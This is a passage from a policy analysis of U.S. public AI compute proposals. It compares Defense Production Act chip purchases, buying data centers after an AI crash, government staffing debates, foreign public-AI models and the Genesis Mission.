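Dodge says several hundred million dollars would pay for "thousands" of Nvidia's H100 chips, at up to $30,000 each. The table shows how many chips each sum would buy at $30,000 each, and compares the sum with the roughly $700 billion that, according to Ramzanali, five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) expected to invest in 2026. The last two columns are calculations.

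| Sum | What it represents | H100 chips at $30,000 | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Limit on purchases without a new law or a waiver | about 1,670 | 0.007% |
| $588 million | Money Congress put into the DPA Fund for fiscal 2024 | 19,600 | 0.08% |
| $750 million | Current cap on the Fund | 25,000 | 0.1% |
| $2 billion | Cap proposed in H.R. 7688 | about 66,700 | 0.3% |

The chip counts are optimistic because they leave nothing for buildings, networking or power. If those took half the money, the $750 million would buy 12,500 chips. The H100 is also no longer Nvidia's newest chip, so a government buying today would find different prices and performance. The companies' investment figure covers everything they build, including the buildings. Even with adjustments for these differences, the hyperscalers' spending would far exceed the Fund's, because they planned to spend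 the equivalent of its entire cap about every nine hours.

The government can spend more than the cap in a year, because the cap applies only to the uncommitted money that the Fund may carry over at the end of a fiscal year and doesn't count what Congress appropriated during that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress provided $10 billion for DPA purchases during the pandemic. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion, with the largest amounts for chemicals, minerals and munitions. At Dodge's price, the full request would buy about a million H100s.

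Congress could make a public cloud much bigger than 25,000 chips. But needing Congress weakens the main attraction of Dodge's plan, which was that a president could act without waiting for it. The DPA lets a president choose what to buy and get it sooner, but the money still comes from Congress, and the Fund currently has only enough for a pilot.

Divided evenly, a pilot of 25,000 chips would give 1,000 research groups year-round use of 25 chips each, which is a lot for a university lab that has none. Agencies could run open-weight models on the chips for sensitive work, or keep them as a backup in case a supplier withdrew, which would address part of the security argument.

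A government cloud with 25,000 chips would do little for the wider public. Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 20,000 eight-chip units, or 160,000 chips, just to add ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing. With 25,000, the government could not offer a popular service or train models to rival the best private ones. It would also put little pressure on prices, because its cloud would not have room for all the businesses unhappy with Amazon. At this size, even the marginal increase in competition that Narechania and Sitaraman expected seems too optimistic.

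### Buying data centers after a crash

Ramzanali's plan starts from the possibility that the private sector has built too much AI infrastructure. In *After the AI Crash*, published in March 2026, Ramzanali argues that companies are investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue. J.P. Morgan analysts expect $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years and estimate that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. Bain consultants put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. In 2025, OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue and Anthropic had $4 billion.

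If investors lose patience, the weakest owners of data centers may become insolvent. Ramzanali points to "neoclouds", which rent spare computing capacity to the hyperscalers, and the special-purpose companies that investors set up to own individual data centers. Their buildings, servers and in some cases power plants might then go on sale at steep discounts, perhaps in court-ordered auctions. Ramzanali proposes that Congress authorize purchases of these assets by the research centers that already run public compute and by the AI computing clusters that some states have created. The assets would form a public cloud, possibly as part of NAIRR.

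This would avoid several of the problems with Dodge's route. The government would get working data centers, with buildings and electricity, rather than just chips. It would displace fewer private customers because it would be buying when others were trying to sell. The national laboratories also already know how to run large computers.

The proposal gives no budget or target size, so it is unclear whether it would produce a modest addition to NAIRR or a serious competitor to Amazon. Buying at a discount would not reduce electricity or payroll costs. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid up the price, which matters because the paper also opposes bailing out AI companies, and a government that overpaid at an auction would be rescuing their creditors.

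Delay is another problem because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Experts already dispute how fast the companies should write them down in their accounts. A bankruptcy can take months or years, and Congress might need as long to agree on a purchase. By then the processors could be outdated, even if the buildings were still excellent. Ramzanali proposes preparing the legislation before a crash, which would help, but Congress seldom sets aside money for a bargain that may never become available.

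The plan also depends on the crash happening, and revenue has grown a lot since the paper's 2025 totals. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic's had reached about $19 billion in March. These are projections rather than a full year's actual sales, but growth on this scale makes the gap look less absurd than it did.

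The gap has not closed. The same report found that OpenAI's figure had barely moved in two months, and $50 billion is less than 8 percent of what J.P. Morgan's analysts thought the whole industry would need. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put the company's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. A crash is therefore possible, but it would be unwise to delay a public cloud until one happens.

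If a crash left many data centers idle, compute would probably be cheap to rent, and a university could get what it needed from a private supplier for a while without the government buying anything. The better reason for the government to buy data centers would be to keep them from going to the hyperscalers, which are more likely than the neoclouds to survive. If the hyperscalers bought their failed competitors' data centers, the cloud market could end up more concentrated than before.

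## Public models, public staff and the role of private companies

Sitaraman and Pascal call for the government to have AI models, data to train them on, and people who understand both, all of which it would still need if it owned data centers.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator leaves open how ambitious the models should be. Some of its proposals are modest, such as "bespoke" applications for the government's own needs. But it also wants public employees and nonprofit researchers to be able to build frontier models, which match the best that companies have, to test them for safety. A small team at an agency can adapt an open-weight model. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute and some of the most sought-after engineers in the world, so an argument for adapting existing models does not automatically support building frontier ones.

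Some of the best evidence that public data helps companies comes from China. Sitaraman and Parek cite research by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, which found that Chinese firms given government surveillance data to build tools for the state went on to develop commercial products faster. But the most valuable public data may be the kind that a democracy should hesitate to share. Scientific data would be a safer place to start.

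### The case against contracting out

Federal agencies often hire contractors to build their technology. Sitaraman and Pascal compare AI with weapons contracting, where projects routinely run late and over budget. The Pentagon still goes back to the same firms because it has few alternatives and has already spent so much. In *Building Public Capacity on Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Eyre (2023) add the civilian example of healthcare.gov, the health insurance website that failed when it opened in 2013. The government relied on 60 contracts worth $1.7 billion for the systems behind it.

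Contracting can also leave a government unable to manage without its contractors. Denmark outsourced its public computer systems for years, until it admitted that it could no longer run them efficiently. One official said the know-how was "in the hands of a few employees at certain vendors". In AI, consultants often depend on the big technology companies. Deloitte advertises its relationship with Amazon's cloud, and McKinsey has a partnership with Google's. Part of what an agency pays a consultant may therefore go to the oligopoly that VPA worries about.

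Lockwood doubts that contracting causes the delays. He says supercomputing projects run late because nobody has built anything like them before, and that government employees would face the same difficulty. His criticism is fair, because the examples show contracts going badly but don't show that public employees would have done the same work better. The closest evidence for that is the record of the U.S. Digital Service, a team of government technologists that the Obama administration set up after the healthcare.gov failure. According to Sitaraman and Eyre, it redesigned the Department of Veterans Affairs' website and built tools for finding Covid vaccines. Those projects succeeded, but building a website is much easier than training a frontier model.

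Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that companies neglect unprofitable work. The technology industry has spent billions of dollars deciding which videos and ads to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. Lockwood replies that hunger, disease and climate change also hurt business. That is true, but a company that paid to reduce hunger would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone, including its competitors, so it would probably do too little.

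This is a good reason for the government to spend money on such problems, but a weaker reason for it to do the work itself, since it could pay a company to build a better benefits system, just as it pays companies to build roads. Sitaraman and Pascal need their other arguments, about cost and lost expertise, to justify having public employees do the work.

### The 2023 staffing proposals

Sitaraman and Eyre, who was then a policy analyst at VPA, proposed two new institutions. A U.S. Artificial Intelligence Service would be a team of specialists in the White House budget office, and the president could create it by executive order. It would help agencies decide whether AI suits a task, build systems with them when it does, and answer regulators' technical questions without making policy. A U.S. Technology Administration, which would need an act of Congress, would put the government's scattered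 technology offices under one Senate-confirmed administrator and give them a larger, steadier budget.

In 2023, the Digital Service, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and 18F, an in-house consultancy at the General Services Administration, had around 400 employees in total, not all of whom knew much about AI. The government spent an estimated $92 billion on information technology in fiscal 2021. Hiring a federal employee took 106 days on average. VPA presented its 2023 proposals to staff at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*.

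The AI Service would have served only civilian agencies, helping them use AI. It would not have run data centers or trained frontier models. It therefore would not have provided most of the staff that Sitaraman and Pascal called for a year later.

It would also have been easy for a later president to undo. Its model was the Digital Service, which President Trump turned into the U.S. DOGE Service in January 2025. His administration closed 18F that March. An agency that Congress had created would have been harder to dismantle, which is a point in favor of the Technology Administration.

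Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that agencies have adopted AI much faster over the past three years, but that a shortage of staff still slows them down, as do a risk-averse culture and problems with procurement and funding.

### Whether the government can hire the people

Sitaraman and Pascal expect "a more affordable mission-driven staff" to build public systems and to judge what private companies offer. Lockwood thinks no such staff exists in AI. To compete with industry, he says, the government would have to pay some engineers more than the president earns. It would also need a clear mission and a workplace that rewards its best people, and he thinks it often has neither. If it trained its own experts, many would leave once they learned what companies would pay them.

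Sitaraman and Eyre had already conceded that agencies cannot match private pay. They proposed creating a prominent new institution that people would be proud to join, and offering appointments of up to four years to technologists who want to serve without making a career of it. That would probably attract some good people. But it fits badly with the argument against contractors, which was that the government loses knowledge when the contract ends, because it also loses knowledge when an employee's term ends. 18F had this problem and began offering some staff terms of up to eight years.

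Lockwood's objection seems right for training frontier models, where the government would compete with the richest companies in the world for the same few people. But he seems too pessimistic about agencies that want to check whether a product works or run an open-weight model on their own machines, because that work requires competent engineers more than famous researchers.

Lockwood's other main objection is that the government already does this successfully. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have provided national computing facilities for decades, largely through contractors. UT-Battelle, for example, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and companies such as IBM and HPE have built machines for the laboratories. Lockwood calls much of the 2024 paper "a giant slap in the face" to these programs. He thinks that absorbing them into the government would make them slower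 and subject them to more rules. When he worked in government supercomputing and Congress failed to pass a budget, his employer, a contractor, kept paying him.

Sitaraman and Pascal had anticipated some of these criticisms. They wrote that public AI would exist alongside private AI without crowding it out. They pointed to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, the internet and Operation Warp Speed as proof that the government can do difficult things. And they called the need to hire many technologists "a feature, not a bug", arguing that building the government's capacity is worthwhile in itself.

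None of this really answers Lockwood's objection about hiring. He feared that the government would lose the competition for staff, not that public AI would crowd out private AI. Public AI could be worthwhile even if the government can't hire the people to build it. The historical examples don't help much either, because the government relied on companies in several of them. DuPont ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium works, and Operation Warp Speed paid drug companies to develop vaccines. Lockwood adds that the government led the way to the moon because nobody could profit from going there, whereas companies can profit from AI.

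The reply about state capacity is a better answer to his point about the laboratories, but it requires VPA to relax its definition of a public option. Sitaraman and Pascal say that a public option must be run by the government, and a contractor runs Oak Ridge. Yet Sitaraman and Parek count a model from Argonne National Laboratory as a public option, even though a University of Chicago company operates Argonne.

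That seems sensible. A laboratory operator is very different from a consultancy, because its scientists often spend their careers working on the government's problems with government-owned machines, and most of them stay if a new operator takes over. They are also outside the civil service pay scale, which makes hiring a little easier. So Lockwood's point about the laboratories is better as an argument about how to build public AI than as an argument against building it.

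### Four approaches

Other governments have made different choices about how much to leave to companies. Sitaraman and Parek sort these choices into four approaches, using examples as of May 2025.

In *outsourced provision*, the government gets AI resources from private companies. The IndiaAI program had arranged access to more than 18,000 GPUs from ten companies, which keep the machines and rent them out at a discount for an initial 36 months. This is quick, and India didn't have to build anything. But the program gives work to the lowest bidders first, and critics feared that these bidders would supply chips near the end of their useful lives. The government also learns less than it would by running the machines, and the arrangement may strengthen companies that are already dominant. Firms belonging to Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani, two of India's most powerful businessmen, are involved.

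In *networked collaboration*, the government pays and a network of universities and research institutes makes the technical decisions. New York's Empire AI began with $275 million from the state and $125 million from its members and other private partners, and the state later announced another $90 million. Empire AI put its computers at the University at Buffalo, near plentiful hydropower, and opened the first part in October 2024. A government can start quickly this way because the researchers are already there, and it can support work with no obvious route to profit. However, these networks are harder to scale because a group of universities needs years of steady funding to compete with companies for staff and equipment. Empire AI is also open only to its members, so startups cannot use it.

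The United Arab Emirates is an example of *state-corporate fusion*. The chairman of G42, its leading AI company, is the president's brother and national security adviser, and a state investment fund owns a stake in the company. A government like this can move fast and hire worldwide. But when the same people regulate an industry and invest in it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision serves the public or the investors.

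Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) is the clearest example of a public option. A national research institute built this supercomputer in 2018, and companies and public researchers can apply to use it. They pay in points, which they can buy or earn by publishing their data. The minimum purchase is about $1,400, and the yearly limit is about $840,000 at the same rate. Thousands of research groups have used ABCI. Because it has a set price and is open to businesses, it is closer to what VPA wants for the United States than anything in the other three cases. But it is small compared with private clouds, and the government has to keep paying for upgrades.

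Any of these approaches can leave a government dependent on Nvidia. Britain avoided this with Dawn, a new supercomputer in Cambridge that uses Intel chips. Sitaraman and Parek write that Isambard, a new supercomputer in Bristol, also uses Intel chips, but Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia's. The case for Intel is that Nvidia's CUDA software ties users to Nvidia's hardware, while Intel's open-source alternative can run on other companies' chips.

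### What the comparison leaves unsettled

*The Global Rise of Public AI* describes these programs but does not measure their results, so it cannot show which approach works best. It does not compare India and Japan on what an hour of computing costs taxpayers, how long researchers wait for computing time, or what they achieve with it. Several of the programs had barely started when the paper appeared.

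Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because governments choose approaches that suit what they already have. Japan could build ABCI because it already had a capable national institute. If ABCI did better than IndiaAI, the reason might be the institute rather than public ownership. The paper's warning that outsourcing will "invariably" lower state capacity is plausible, but it is based on a book about American government, not on the cases. A convincing test would compare similar agencies in one country, some that outsourced and some that did not.

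Sitaraman and Parek also say that a country can take different approaches at different layers, so the categories overlap. They put the United Arab Emirates under fusion but call its Falcon language model a public option. A state research institute developed Falcon, which was comparable in some respects to models from Google and Meta, according to early reports.

But they also define public options as coexisting with "an independent private sector", and the largest Emirati AI company is hardly independent of the state. Falcon's independent competitors are mostly foreign. Falcon therefore meets the test of public ownership much more clearly than that of coexistence. It also lacks accountability to voters, the main benefit VPA expects from public ownership, because the Emirates are a federation of monarchies.

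### AuroraGPT and the Genesis Mission

AuroraGPT was the American model that Sitaraman and Parek classed with Falcon. Argonne National Laboratory was still training it in 2025 as a research assistant for scientists. The laboratory's *AuroraGPT* describes a planned series of models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The only model it reports as complete, AuroraGPT-7B-2T, adapts the design of Meta's Llama 3. Argonne trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and its name indicates about 7 billion parameters.

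Argonne National Laboratory calls AuroraGPT a pilot project for developing methods that other scientists can use. It was not really meant to compete with commercial models, and it was never a serious rival to them. Argonne paid for it from internal research funds, according to Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025). By September 2025, Argonne was offering researchers about 30 models, including four versions of AuroraGPT. Most of the others were open-weight models from companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, including a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta.

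Argonne runs AI models on its own computers so that scientists can use them without a commercial cloud. The range of models it offers may matter more than any single model. In September 2025, only people at Argonne and users of its computing facility had access to the service. By 2026, when Nextgov/FCW published *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*, the Energy Department was counting the service as part of a much larger program. 01net's *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* reports that researchers from several other national laboratories also use it. The service is a working public option for scientists, and Argonne did not need to train a frontier model to provide it.

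The larger program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the program, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes contributions from several federal agencies. In 2024 the department had asked for $455 million for a similar initiative called FASST, an amount Sitaraman and Pascal thought might be too little. Genesis had selected 297 projects by October 2026, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026).

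Companies play a large part in the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The pledges are for AI tools and computing credits, which probably cost the companies less than their face value and may win them future customers. Large teams applying for one $293 million round of grants had to include a private partner. The first 278 awards announced involved more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits.

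Genesis therefore combines several of the categories in VPA's scheme. The national laboratories, with their supercomputers and scientific data, form a research network of the kind that Sitaraman and Parek call networked collaboration. Argonne's service is close to a public option, though only for researchers. The companies' credits are outsourced provision, much like the donations to NAIRR. Genesis is not state-corporate fusion, because the government works with its partners through grants and agreements and does not need to own them.

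Companies have a larger role in the program's own language model than they had in AuroraGPT. In July 2026 the startup Arcee AI announced that it would build an open-weight model for scientific research with the Energy Department. According to *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee is responsible for training the model and finding the compute, although the department owns some of the most powerful supercomputers in the world. The laboratories will supply data, design tests and check the results.

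This arrangement avoids part of the dependence that VPA fears. Once Arcee releases the weights, a laboratory can run the model on its own machines for years, whatever happens to the company. But Arcee's engineers will have learned the most about how to train it, so the government may have to hire a company again when it wants a better model.

Genesis may also compete with other public research for money. Its director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office has diverted research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).
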